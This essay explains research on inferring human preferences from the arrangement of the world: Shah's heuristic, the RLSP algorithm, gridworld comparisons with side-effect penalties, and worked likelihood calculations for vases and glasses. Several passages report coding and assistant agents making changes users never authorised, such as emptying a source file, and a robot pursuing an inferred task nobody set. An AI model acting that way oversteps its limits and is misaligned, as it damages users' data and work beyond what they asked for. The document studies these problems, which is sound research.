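# Recurring patterns in the world as evidence of human preferences: intact vases, upright glasses and laptops on desks

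## What the heuristic claims and where it came from

In most homes and offices, vases are intact, glasses stand upright and laptops sit on desks. People create and maintain these arrangements, mostly without thinking, and rarely say they want them. In February 2019 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) in Berkeley, used these three examples to suggest that a machine could learn such unspoken preferences by observing its surroundings. "Patterns that wouldn't have happened without humans are likely something humans care about," he wrote.

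The sentence comes from preference learning, the part of AI research that tries to work out what people want so that machines can act on it. Researchers in this field usually study what people do. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper behind Shah's remark, lists as sources of evidence about preferences the rewards people write down for a machine, the way they carry out a task, the choices they make and the ratings they give. It then proposes adding the condition in which people have left their surroundings.

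### What the claim contains

A *state of the world* is how things are arranged at one moment, as an observer finds them. A *recurring pattern* is a feature that the observer finds repeatedly across places or times. An observer who sees one upright glass learns only about one table. But if nearly every glass in a city stands upright, in kitchens whose owners have never met, accident is a poor explanation. The observer can establish this by counting, without knowing what a glass is for.

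Counting how often a pattern occurs doesn't show whether it "wouldn't have happened without humans", because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The observer also needs a *no-human baseline*, which is how often the pattern would occur if people did nothing to produce or maintain it. For laptops on desks, this baseline is zero. Snow on high mountains recurs just as reliably, but it would be there anyway, so human preferences don't help explain it.

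A world without people would contain no smashed laptops either, because it would contain no laptops. The heuristic therefore relies heavily on another comparison, the *indifferent-human baseline*, which is how often the pattern would occur if people were active nearby but did not care about it. Shah uses this comparison in his summary for his Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He describes an upright vase as an unstable equilibrium, meaning that a small knock is enough to end it. If people did not mind broken vases, some would be lying about by now. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) make the same argument about a clean floor in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*. The residents would have put dirt there if they had wanted it, and somebody would eventually have walked through in dirty shoes if they had not minded either way.

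*Upkeep* is the effort or care people put into creating a pattern or keeping it from decaying, and it explains the difference between the indifferent-human baseline and what the observer finds. It can be very slight, such as walking around a vase instead of into it. If a pattern needs no upkeep, the observer can't infer a preference from it. A vase gathers dust under almost any preferences its owner might have, as Shah and Krasheninnikov note, so the dust is not evidence that the owner wants the vase to be dusty.

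Shah says "likely", so the heuristic can sometimes lead to *over-reading*, which means inferring a preference from a pattern that does not express one. The claim also runs only from pattern to preference. It leaves open how many *missed preferences* there are, meaning real preferences that the observed patterns do not reveal.

Shah paired the heuristic with a related intuition that the world around people is surprisingly orderly. Where we find such order, a human was probably responsible for it and cared about it. He called this order "low-entropy", which here loosely means that few arrangements of the parts would produce it. The pieces of a vase can form a vase in very few ways but can lie as shards in an enormous number of ways, so a random disturbance may well break a vase but will almost never reassemble one. An intact vase is therefore some evidence that somebody has been looking after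 it.

The intuition about order works on a single object, while the heuristic about patterns needs many. But to find order surprising, the observer must already have some idea of how things would look if nobody had made an effort. Both assume that people do not put a lot of work into something unless they care about it, an idea that Lindner and Shah (2021) later restated in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*.

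### The preferences nobody states

The difficulty that Shah hoped to ease comes from the way engineers tell machines what to do. In reinforcement learning a machine tries out actions and gradually settles on those that earn the highest score. The score comes from a *reward function*, a rule that scores states, which researchers use to represent what a person wants or what a machine should pursue. The rule refers only to certain *features*, properties of a state such as the number of broken vases. Shah and colleagues use a simple form, a weighted sum:

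r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

Each f(s) is the value of one feature in state s, and each θ is the weight that feature carries.

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. Let f₁ be 1 once the box has arrived, and let f₂ be the number of broken vases. A designer thinking about the box sets the weight θ₁ to 1 and leaves θ₂ at 0. Arriving with the vase intact then scores 1×1 + 0×0 = 1, and arriving with it broken scores 1×1 + 0×1 = 1. The two outcomes tie, so the robot goes through the vase if that route is even slightly quicker. Researchers mean only this when they call a machine indifferent to whatever its reward function leaves out. The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change a machine makes while doing its task that the task did not require.

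Amodei and colleagues point out that a designer may not be able to list in advance every disruption a robot could cause. They grant that a penalty for broken vases would fix the vase example, but the robot might still short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a robot waiter that earns a reward of 1 for each dish it serves and has a reason to hurry. It might track dirt and oil onto the furniture, knock over a cabinet of wine bottles, slide plates into people's glasses, or bring dishes that nobody at the table wants.

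Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that designers forget such things because people are so used to clean furniture and standing glasses that the preference never comes to mind, and because there are far too many such preferences to write down. Older AI research faced a related difficulty, called the *frame problem*, because anyone who describes an action formally must also specify what stays the same.

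One response is to penalise change as such. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the vase again and set an omelette beside it. A robot can cross the room without breaking the vase, but nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. Their proposal subtracts a penalty from the task reward in proportion to how far the current state departs from a baseline state, for instance the state that would have come about had the machine done nothing. With the right scaling, the penalty outweighs the moment saved by walking into the vase and does not outweigh the reward for the omelette. (Their use of "baseline" differs from the one above. To find their baseline one imagines the machine away; to find the no-human baseline one imagines the people away.)

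Shah and Krasheninnikov object that such penalties also apply to changes people want. A robot whose owner asks for coffee might go out and buy a cup, because making one would have an "impact" on the water and the coffee maker. To prevent only the bad changes, a machine needs some idea of which changes people would mind.

The problem also occurs in real AI systems. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer. Each of the 150 tasks had a hidden check for one particular kind of damage. Leading agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the damage. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and does not add the same text again on a second run. The agent meets that condition by emptying the source file,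 which the user had neither asked for nor thought to forbid.

Chen and colleagues built the benchmark from cases in which weaker agents had already caused the damage, so the 37% does not estimate how often this happens in everyday use. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers more ordinary work, although every task still contains a trap. In it, 11 models each made one attempt at 201 requests involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Much of this comes from ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counts any change made before a clarifying question as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, the rate among runs that met the goal is 4.1%, which would still mean a fair number of unauthorised changes from an assistant that works all day.

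### From several vases to one room

Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that side effects will probably be bad on average, because they disturb "a status quo state that may reflect human preferences". They saw this as a reason for caution, while Shah and colleagues treated it as evidence of what people want. If people have been shaping a room to suit themselves, the room contains information about their preferences, which a machine could use to fill in weights that the designer left at zero. Once people have arranged things as they like them, most changes make the arrangement worse, which also explains why "do nothing" so often looks like a sensible default for a robot.

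Shah says that when the project began, he imagined a more complicated room than the one in the paper, because he thought at the time that it needed repeated elements, such as several intact vases. A machine that found many whole vases and no broken ones could infer that it should keep vases whole, without any information about how vases break.

The room in the paper has only one vase, which is enough if a machine is given the *dynamics*, the rules by which the world changes with and without human action. In the paper's notation these are probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ comes next if somebody takes action a in state s. The vase breaks if somebody walks into it, never mends, and otherwise stays as it is. A machine with these rules can work out how the room would probably look by now if its owner had not cared. This gives it an indifferent-human baseline for a vase it has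 seen only once.

Repetition is a much weaker guide to human preferences without the dynamics. Shah and colleagues write that, given a single state and no dynamics, it is hard to tell whether humans created a given feature of that state at all. They also supplied the features by hand. Shah did not think the need for dynamics was fatal, since dynamics are empirical facts that a capable machine could learn without knowing anything about human values. He was less sure about features, which might also be empirical facts or might seem natural only because people already see the world in terms of them.

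Shah and colleagues adapted *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary IRL needs a record of somebody acting, for example a person who walks around the vase every morning. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), is given only the room as the person left it and has to reconstruct what the person might have done beforehand.

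The sentence about recurring patterns came after the experiments. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (14 February 2019) announces two posts about the recent paper. One is the general introduction with Krasheninnikov. In the other, Shah gives his own opinions of the work and offers recurring patterns and surprising order as further ways to see why the idea is plausible. RLSP works from a single state and was not designed to find patterns across many places. Its results are therefore evidence about whether a machine can tell what people have taken care over, and only indirect evidence about whether recurrence adds anything.

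Shah hoped to use the inferred preferences to prevent some bad outcomes and to learn more about what people want without asking them more questions. He did not want a machine to treat these preferences as a complete account of what people value and pursue them without restraint. The idea became the subject of his doctoral work, which CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* announced on 1 January 2021. *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* concludes from a theoretical analysis that the state of the world is best suited to showing what a machine should leave alone, which is also what a person is most likely to forget to mention.

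## The intact vase: inferring a preference from one room

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how a single intact vase can be evidence of a preference. Suppose Alice has crossed her room ten times since the vase arrived. Each time, she could take either of two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase and breaks it. After the tenth trip, a robot enters and finds the vase intact.

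If Alice is indifferent to the vase, she takes the safe route half the time, and the vase survives all ten trips with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If she cares about the vase and avoids it on 99% of her trips, it survives with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. An intact vase is therefore about 926 times more probable if she cares than if she is indifferent, a figure called the *likelihood ratio*. A robot that considered only these two possibilities and started out 1% confident that Alice cared would now be about 90% confident.

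The ratio is large because an indifferent Alice would almost certainly have broken the vase by now. After a single trip, the ratio would be 0.99 / 0.5, or about 2, and the robot would learn very little. If the route through the vase were such a detour that even an indifferent Alice took it only 1% of the time, the ratio would be about 1 no matter how many trips she made.

The example of Alice and her vase comes from Shah and colleagues. Their robot has a harder problem, because it doesn't know which way Alice walked and has to consider that she might care about carpets or doors as well as vases, each to any degree.

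### Simulating the past

Shah and Krasheninnikov first describe a method that would take far too long to run. For every possible reward function, the robot simulates what Alice would have done if she had wanted what that function rewards, and it keeps the reward functions that lead to the room it sees. RLSP gets much the same answer with a manageable amount of computing.

It starts from the same weighted sum of features as before and treats the weights θ as unknown. The features in the vase room are the number of broken vases, whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and whether she is at each door.

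RLSP then needs a model of how Alice acts, given some set of weights. Shah and colleagues assume that she is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that she usually picks the better action but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes fewer of them when more is at stake. The probability that she takes action a in state s at time t is

πₜ(a | s, θ) = exp(Qₜ(s, a)) / Σ exp(Qₜ(s, a′))

Here Qₜ(s, a) is roughly the total reward she can expect if she takes that action, counting the present state and everything that follows. The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two actions are equally good, she picks each half the time. If one is better by 1 point, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 4.6 points, 99% of the time. (Strictly, Q also includes a bonus for keeping many acceptable options open. The model comes from Maximum Causal Entropy IRL,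 which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010, and "entropy" refers to this bonus.)

A model without mistakes would be simpler, but it would rule out a careful Alice as soon as she broke one vase by accident.

The next step is to calculate how probable the observed room is for a given set of weights. Write s₀ for the room as the robot finds it and s₋ₙ for the room n steps earlier. Then

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋ₙ) ∏ πₜ(aₜ | sₜ, θ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

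The first factor, p(s₋ₙ), is the probability that the world started in a particular state. Inside the product, π is the probability that Alice chose each action, and T is the probability that each action had the result it did. Multiplying these together gives the probability of one complete past. The Σ then adds up the probabilities of every past that ends in the room the robot sees, because the robot doesn't know which one happened.

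Two trips are enough to work this out by hand. Let each moment with a broken vase cost Alice w points, and let the vase be intact at the start. She can go around it twice, at a cost of 0. She can go around it and then through it, at a cost of w, since the vase is broken only at the end. Or she can go through it on the first trip and take either route on the second, which gives two more pasts that cost 2w each. When actions have certain results, the model makes the probability of each past proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Only the first past leaves an intact vase, so

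p(intact | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w) + 2 exp(−2w))

If Alice is indifferent, w is 0 and the probability is 0.25. It rises to 0.61 for w = 1 and 0.95 for w = 3. If she enjoys broken vases and w is −1, it is 0.05.

RLSP searches for the weights that make the observed room most probable. It uses *gradient ascent*: it starts with a guess, works out which small change to the weights would raise the probability fastest, makes that change and repeats. In a world without chance, the direction of the change for a single past is the difference between the features Alice met in that past and those she would meet on average under the current guess. In the example, an indifferent Alice would spend an average of 1.25 of her two steps with a broken vase. The past that fits the room contains no such steps, so RLSP lowers the weight on broken vases. At w = 1 the average is 0.55, so the change is in the same direction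 but smaller.

Several pasts usually fit the room. RLSP averages their directions, giving more weight to pasts that are more probable under the current guess.

In the two-trip example, the search would never stop, because a larger w always makes the intact vase a little more probable. Shah and colleagues add a Gaussian prior, a starting assumption that weights near zero are more plausible than extreme ones. With a standard deviation of 1, the search settles at about w = 0.73. The size of an inferred weight therefore depends partly on the programmer's choice of prior.

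The final state of a room depends partly on luck. Alice might leave a glass on the very edge of a table and find it still standing an hour later, but she could not have known that it would survive. Ordinary IRL doesn't need to correct for such luck if it has many recordings of a person's behaviour, because good and bad luck cancel out. RLSP has only one final state and no recordings, so Shah and colleagues derived an exact gradient that corrects for outcomes Alice could not have foreseen.

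The number of possible pasts also grows quickly. With five possible moves at each step, ten steps allow almost ten million sequences. RLSP avoids listing them all. It works backwards from the last step to find what Alice would do in each state, then forwards from the first step to find how probable each state is. It still has to list every possible state, which is feasible for a room of a few squares with one vase, but not for a real house.

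Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples many sets of weights to show which ones the evidence doesn't rule out. They dropped it after some initial experiments because it was slower and noisier. Its advantage is that a robot could use it to identify where it is uncertain and then ask Alice.

### Four small worlds

A robot that follows only the inferred reward will probably stand still. RLSP assumes that Alice was working towards the room as it is, so that room is very likely to score highest. Shah and colleagues therefore built *gridworlds*, small boards on which a robot moves one square at a time, each with a true reward and a stated reward that leaves out some of what Alice wants. The robot follows a combination of the stated and inferred rewards, and the researchers measure how much of the true reward it earns.

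They compared RLSP with three other methods. The simplest follows the stated reward alone. Another subtracts points whenever the features differ from those the robot found on arrival. The third is *relative reachability*, the penalty for side effects that Krakovna and colleagues proposed:

penalty = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

In this formula, s is the current state, s′ is the state that would exist if the robot had done nothing, and R(s; y) measures how easily the robot can get from s to a state y. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all |S| possible states. Suppose a room has two vases and its state depends only on which of them are broken, so there are four possible states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty that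 grows with the damage, because a robot penalised only for being unable to return to the baseline would receive the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

The results, when the robot knows what the world looked like before Alice began, are as follows.

| Method | Vase room | Toy train | Apples | Batteries (easy) | Batteries (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward alone | fails | fails | fails | succeeds | fails |
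| Penalty on deviations | succeeds | fails | fails | only if the penalty is small | fails |
| Relative reachability | succeeds | succeeds | fails | only if the penalty is small | fails |
| RLSP | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

In the vase room, Alice has been walking to one door and asks the robot to go to a different, purple door. The shortest path goes through the vase. RLSP infers a negative weight on broken vases, so the robot walks around it. RLSP also mistakenly infers a small liking for carpets, because Alice's likely paths happen to cross them and such a liking makes those paths a little easier to explain.

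Both penalties also keep the vase intact. The vase room therefore shows that RLSP can recover the preference, but gives no reason to choose RLSP over simply making the robot cautious.

The toy train is the first world where the methods differ. The train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that avoids deviations breaks it immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. Relative reachability prevents this because nobody can repair the train. RLSP also avoids breaking the train, and it puts no weight on the train's position. The train would have moved around the track whatever Alice wanted, so its position doesn't help explain her behaviour.

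The apple world has three trees and a basket, and the stated reward is zero everywhere. The basket was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. RLSP infers that she wants apples in the basket, and the robot then picks more. Some of the inferred weights are again odd, including a small positive weight on carrying apples.

Neither penalty can produce this behaviour at any strength. A penalty only subtracts points, so if the task is worth no points, the best possible total is zero, which the robot gets by doing nothing.

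The battery world has a train that stops after ten steps without a new battery. There were two spare batteries when Alice started, and one is left. The true reward is for keeping the train running and being at the purple door. Alice states both parts of this reward in the easy version but only the door in the hard version.

In the hard version, both penalties count using the battery as a side effect, because nobody replaces it and the robot loses the option of having it later. Relative reachability also does not penalize the train stopping, because the train would have stopped if the robot had done nothing. The robot therefore has a reason to save the battery but none to keep the train running. In the easy version, the reward for a running train can outweigh the penalty, but only if the penalty is small.

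RLSP infers from the missing battery and the running train that Alice has been keeping the train going. The robot delivers the remaining battery and otherwise waits at the door. However, RLSP also gives a negative weight to batteries, since a wish to get rid of them would explain the state of the room almost as well as a wish to keep the train running. Both wishes lead to the same action here, but they might lead to different actions in a house with a drawer full of spare batteries.

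RLSP failed in a fifth world, where the vase stood far from any route Alice was likely to take.

Since a real robot would rarely know how things looked before Alice began, Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with every possible starting state treated as equally likely. The robot still succeeded in all four worlds, though some weights became smaller. For example, if the basket might already have held an apple, Alice may have picked fewer, so she seems less keen on them. The robot no longer wrongly inferred that Alice likes carpets, because RLSP now included many more possible paths, plenty of which missed the carpets.

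### Is picking the apples a success?

The apples and the hard battery world are the two cases where RLSP clearly does better than relative reachability. In both, the robot does something nobody asked it to do.

Researchers who work on side effects might well count harvesting apples without instructions as a fault. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), a robot should depart from its default behaviour only to complete its current task. Any other departure is *interference*, such as taking food away from a person so that it will still be there later. By that definition, the apple-harvesting robot is interfering. Shah and colleagues themselves write that it is unclear whether learning such tasks is desirable, because the robot might carry out the task it has inferred instead of the one Alice sets. The apples are good evidence that a room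 can contain information about its owner's goals, but they don't settle whether a robot should act on that information.

The 2020 paper builds on earlier penalties by proposing extra reward for a robot that remains able to complete possible future tasks. A robot that breaks the vase loses some of this reward because it can't later put flowers in it. Simply rewarding reversibility stops working once the task requires something irreversible. A robot that has to break eggs for an omelette has already lost that reward, so it loses nothing more by setting the kitchen on fire. Rewarding the ability to complete future tasks avoids this problem. But the method treats every possible future goal as equally likely, so it preserves options regardless of whether people would want them. It also needs somebody to specify what "doing nothing" means.

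Neither side used neutral test worlds. Shah and colleagues designed theirs to show the properties of RLSP, and each one includes a person who has been acting on her preferences. The worlds that Krakovna and colleagues used for relative reachability have no such history. In one of them, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the robot earns its reward by taking the vase off. If the robot is penalized for deviating from what would have happened had it done nothing from the start, it then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without it. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by restarting the comparison at each step.

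Shah expected RLSP to fail on these worlds because nobody had arranged them to suit their own preferences, so he did not try it there. He thought a much more capable version could solve most of them if they appeared in a more realistic setting. That prediction is open to doubt, but his point about the tests is fair, because a method that infers preferences from how a room came to be arranged can't do much with a room that has no such history.

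### How long Alice has been acting

RLSP takes as input the number of steps Alice took before the robot arrived. Shah and colleagues call this her planning horizon, because the model also assumes she planned over exactly that period. They tested what happens when the robot uses the wrong horizon and the starting state is unknown.

The robot does worse if it assumes too short a horizon, because someone who has taken only one or two actions could have had almost any goal, so RLSP can't infer much about what Alice wants. The calculation at the start shows the same effect, where one trip gives a ratio of 2 and ten trips give 926.

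If the assumed horizon is too long, RLSP still infers what to avoid, since a vase that seems to have survived for longer is even stronger evidence that Alice took care. But it becomes worse at recognising tasks. If Alice had 100 steps and collected only two apples, she can't have wanted apples very much. In the battery world, the only past that fits is one where Alice waited until the 98th step to put in the battery, and hardly any reward function would make her do that.

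Even in the vase example, assuming a long horizon leads the robot to the right answer but makes it too confident. If somebody bought the vase only yesterday, a robot that assumes Alice has passed it 100 times would mistake one day's luck for evidence of months of care. This does no harm in the gridworlds because Alice does want the vase intact.

When RLSP used the wrong horizon, the robot's performance fell gradually towards what it would have achieved with the stated reward alone. Shah and colleagues conclude that the method does not hurt performance, though they add that this may be true only in gridworlds. Real people make long plans with many stages, and a robot that sees only part of a plan could infer something quite wrong.

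By contrast, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) report in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that assuming a shorter horizon than the true one often gives better results in ordinary IRL. They explain that a shorter horizon allows fewer kinds of behaviour, so the method is less likely to overfit a small number of recordings. The two results are compatible because changing the horizon in ordinary IRL leaves the recordings the same, while in RLSP the horizon also determines how long the vase has been at risk, so shortening it discards evidence.

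Uncertainty about horizons also arises elsewhere in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers people who want the same things but look ahead over different periods, such as users of a health app who choose short-term or long-term goals. According to the paper, existing IRL research had not explained how to infer what such people want when nobody knows how far ahead each of them is looking.

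RLSP also assumes that Alice's plans end at the moment the robot arrives, which Shah later called a mistake. In reality, her plans extend beyond that moment. If the robot turns up the day before she moves house, it may conclude that she likes having her living room full of boxes. Shah says the team took the assumption from Maximum Causal Entropy IRL, where it makes more sense, and noticed the problem only when the project was nearly finished. They left it in because the existing version worked well enough.

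### Adding the inferred reward to the task

Once RLSP has inferred Alice's weights, the robot still has to do what she asked. Shah and colleagues add the two rewards together:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

θ_spec contains the weights of the stated reward, and λ is a number that determines how much the stated task counts. The researchers tuned λ for every world, and tuned the other methods in the same way. That makes for a fair comparison, but somebody who brings a robot home has no list of true preferences to tune it with.

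The two rewards almost inevitably conflict, because the inferred reward usually favours the room as it is, while people give robots tasks when they want something to change. In Shah and Krasheninnikov's example, Alice has been living in a messy room, so her inferred reward won't favour tidiness, even if she has now asked the robot to tidy.

Whether adding the two rewards works depends on their relative sizes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that RLSP gives 0.5 points to each sock on the floor and −2 to a broken vase. The stated reward gives 1 point for each sock in the laundry basket and 0.1 for finishing early, which the robot can do by going through the vase. If λ is the weight on the stated reward, picking up a sock is worthwhile when λ is above 0.5, and breaking the vase is worthwhile only when λ is above 20. Any value in between gives a tidy room and an intact vase. But suppose Alice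 drops socks so regularly that RLSP gives them 3 points each, and there is so little evidence about the vase that RLSP gives a broken one only −0.2. The robot then picks up socks only when λ is above 3 and spares the vase only when λ is below 2, so no value of λ gives both a tidy room and an intact vase.

Shah and colleagues tried a more Bayesian approach, which starts by assuming that Alice wants what the stated reward describes, then updates that assumption using the state of the room. The results were very similar, with some signs that plain addition was slightly more robust. They point out that the starting assumption is also predictably wrong. Alice requests a task because it hasn't been done yet, so the preferences that shaped the room will probably differ from those in her request.

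A better solution might be to divide the inferred reward into two parts. One would contain the task Alice was doing, such as walking to her usual door, and the other the conditions she kept to along the way, such as not breaking vases. The robot would drop her old task, keep the conditions and add the new task. A single room gives the robot little evidence for telling the two parts apart. Shah and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same across several people with different goals, or across one person's changing goals. The method would then depend on repetition, which it otherwise doesn't need.

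Someone also has to decide how much a side-effect penalty counts. Shah worried that relative reachability may have no good setting, because a penalty strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would also prevent much of what people want from the machine. He had the same worry about *attainable utility preservation*, a related method that penalises a machine for changing its ability to pursue a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation and replaces the fixed setting with one that adjusts during use, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur.

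RLSP does not guarantee safety from catastrophes, and Shah did not intend the inferred preferences as a machine's utility function, a complete measure of how good every outcome is. One of his reasons was that a machine can't do better than the people it learns from unless it has a good model of their mistakes. Without one, it should mostly leave things alone.

A commenter was puzzled that Shah had compared RLSP with impact measures, the general name for penalties on large changes, since he wasn't aiming to prevent catastrophe, which seemed to be their main purpose. Shah replied that he had not meant RLSP to replace them. If he had to say what would prevent a catastrophe, he thought it would be a wider system that follows human norms, with RLSP as one part. He admitted that he could not explain how the idea would lead to solving AI safety, but he thought it was important that the state of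 the world contains so much information about what people care about.

### What the programmers supplied

The robot in the vase room sees very little, so it relies heavily on the dynamics its programmers supplied, which describe how the room changes. Any mistake in the dynamics leads directly to a mistake about preferences. If they didn't model dust settling by itself, the robot would infer that Alice wanted a dusty vase.

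Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) make a similar assessment in their survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. They credit RLSP with taking human preferences into account, which the usual penalties don't do, but note that it requires known dynamics. Relative reachability, its main rival, also requires them.

Unlike relative reachability, RLSP needs a list of features. The designer in the story forgot to say that vases should stay whole, but somebody included "number of broken vases" among the handful of things that Alice might care about. RLSP therefore only has to find the sign and size of that feature's weight. It doesn't have to discover that vases are worth thinking about, which is arguably the harder part of the problem that forgetful designers face.

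The list also excludes many unhelpful reward functions. If a reward function could score states in any way, the robot could explain the room perfectly by supposing that Alice gives 1 point to this exact arrangement and 0 to all others. That reward wouldn't help the robot decide what to do next, because every change would be equally bad. Ordinary IRL has the same problem, but Shah notes that RLSP has less evidence to solve it with.

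He also acknowledged that this makes the method fragile. The same commenter asked how it would compare with putting recording devices on many people and applying ordinary IRL to months of their behaviour. Shah guessed that both would give bad results, but that the recordings would do better because they contain far more data and because RLSP is more sensitive to small errors in the dynamics or features. With Lindner, he later tried to learn the dynamics and features instead of writing them by hand.

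Today's language models know a lot about how the world works, so they may be able to make such inferences without anyone supplying a list. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, come fairly close to testing this. They gave 16 models 205 simple requests in simulated environments, mostly based on the actions available on an iPhone. Each request had unstated requirements that the model could discover by looking around. For example, a user who asks to delete old documents to free up space presumably doesn't mean active projects or files without a backup. The models did not see the rules that determined the effects of their actions. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of the scenarios.

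The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often models get everyday requests wrong. Stronger models have appeared since. The test also mixes several abilities. A model may know from general experience that people want to keep files that have no backup, and then it only has to check which files those are. Alice's robot had to infer the preference from an intact vase, but it already knew everything else.

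## Upright glasses and cliffs without signs: what repetition shows

Shah's examples are about vases, glasses and laptops in general. An observer who can see many of them might hope to skip RLSP's reconstruction of the past. Instead of working out what happened at each table, the observer would count the upright glasses and compare the total with the number people would have left upright if they didn't care.

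A simple model with invented numbers shows how much such a count is worth. People knock over a standing glass at a rate of k times a day, and somebody sets a fallen one upright at a rate of r times a day. After a while the two processes balance, so that as many glasses fall each day as people pick up. If u is the share that are standing, then k × u = r × (1 − u), which gives

u = r / (r + k)

Let k be 0.05, so that a glass stands for twenty days on average before someone knocks it over. People who care about upright glasses stand a fallen one back up after about a day, so their r is 1. People who don't care do so only occasionally, perhaps because the glass is in the way when they wipe the table, and their r is 0.05. The upright share is then 1/1.05, or about 0.95, among people who care and 0.05/0.10, or 0.50, among people who don't.

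A single upright glass is therefore only 1.9 times more probable if people care. But if the observer finds twenty upright glasses with independent histories, the ratios multiply to about 395,000. Each glass lying on its side instead divides that total by 20. With four of the twenty on their sides, the ratio falls to about 2.5, and with five, the evidence favours indifference by about 8 to 1.

If the glasses were heavy tumblers that people knock over once in a thousand days, k would be 0.001. The upright share would be 0.999 if people care and 0.98 if they don't. Twenty upright tumblers would then give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, even though the count is twenty out of twenty, as it was for the glasses. The observer would need almost 700 upright tumblers to match the evidence from the twenty glasses. The strength of the evidence depends on the difference between what caring people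 and indifferent people would leave behind, so when that difference is small, each repetition adds little.

The gap can also shrink for reasons that have nothing to do with the glasses:

| Situation | Upright if people care | Upright if they don't | Likelihood ratio from 20 upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, k = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 395,000 |
| Heavy tumblers, k = 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 1.5 |
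| Glasses in a café that opened yesterday with all of them upright | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Glasses among indifferent people who tidy more, r = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 33 |

The last row shows the effect of getting the indifferent-human baseline wrong. An observer who assumes that indifferent people rarely tidy, when in fact they tidy fairly often, will get 395,000 when the right answer is 33. The error is a factor of 1.6 for one glass and about 12,000 for twenty, because repetition multiplies errors in the baseline along with the evidence.

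For glasses, the useful comparison is the indifferent-human baseline, because people are the main reason that glasses both fall over and get picked up. The no-human baseline is not much help because nobody bumps into the table in an empty house, so a glass that the last resident put down may stand there for decades.

The observer also can't work out the missing rates from the count, because the upright share depends only on r, the rate at which people right fallen glasses, divided by k, the rate at which glasses fall. The observer would find 95% of glasses upright if k were 0.05 and people were attentive, but also if k were 0.0025 and people were indifferent. To tell these cases apart, the observer has to know how easily the glasses fall.

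Repetition is more useful when conditions vary. On a ferry in rough water, glasses might topple ten times as often as at home. If 95% of them are upright there too, somebody must be righting them ten times as fast. An indifferent crew with r = 0.05 would leave only 9% upright, so six upright glasses on the ferry are stronger evidence that someone wants them upright than twenty at home.

The model treats k as a fact about glasses, which is an important simplification because people partly choose it. A family may have bought heavy tumblers because their old glasses kept falling over. In that case the purchase is the upkeep, and an observer who takes the tumblers as given will miss the family's preference for upright glasses.

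### One waiter and twenty glasses

The figure of 395,000 holds only if each glass has its own history. Suppose instead that all twenty stand in one restaurant, where a waiter sets every glass upright before the evening service, and there is a 10% chance that he has just finished when the observer walks in. The observer will then find twenty upright glasses about 10% of the time even if the diners are indifferent. If the diners care, the probability is about 44%, so the likelihood ratio is only 4.4. Adding more glasses to the same restaurant can never raise the ratio above 10, because the probability if the diners are indifferent never falls below 10% and no probability can be more than 100%.

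The glasses are still good evidence that the waiter, or the owner who pays him, wants them upright. But that is one preference with twenty visible effects. To learn about the diners, the observer would have to look at tables the waiter doesn't serve, or at restaurants with different staff. Even upright glasses in a hundred restaurants may have a single cause if the restaurants belong to a chain with a manual on how to lay tables.

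Looking at one glass repeatedly raises the same difficulty. In the model with indifferent people and k = 0.05, whether a glass is standing today has a correlation of 0.9 with whether it was standing yesterday, and the correlation takes about a month to fall to 0.05. Checking a glass every minute for twenty minutes therefore gives roughly as much evidence as checking it once.

RLSP and its successor don't address this, because they treat the state of the world as the work of one person. Lindner and Shah acknowledge that in any realistic setting many people act at once and constrain one another, and they expect this to require new algorithms.

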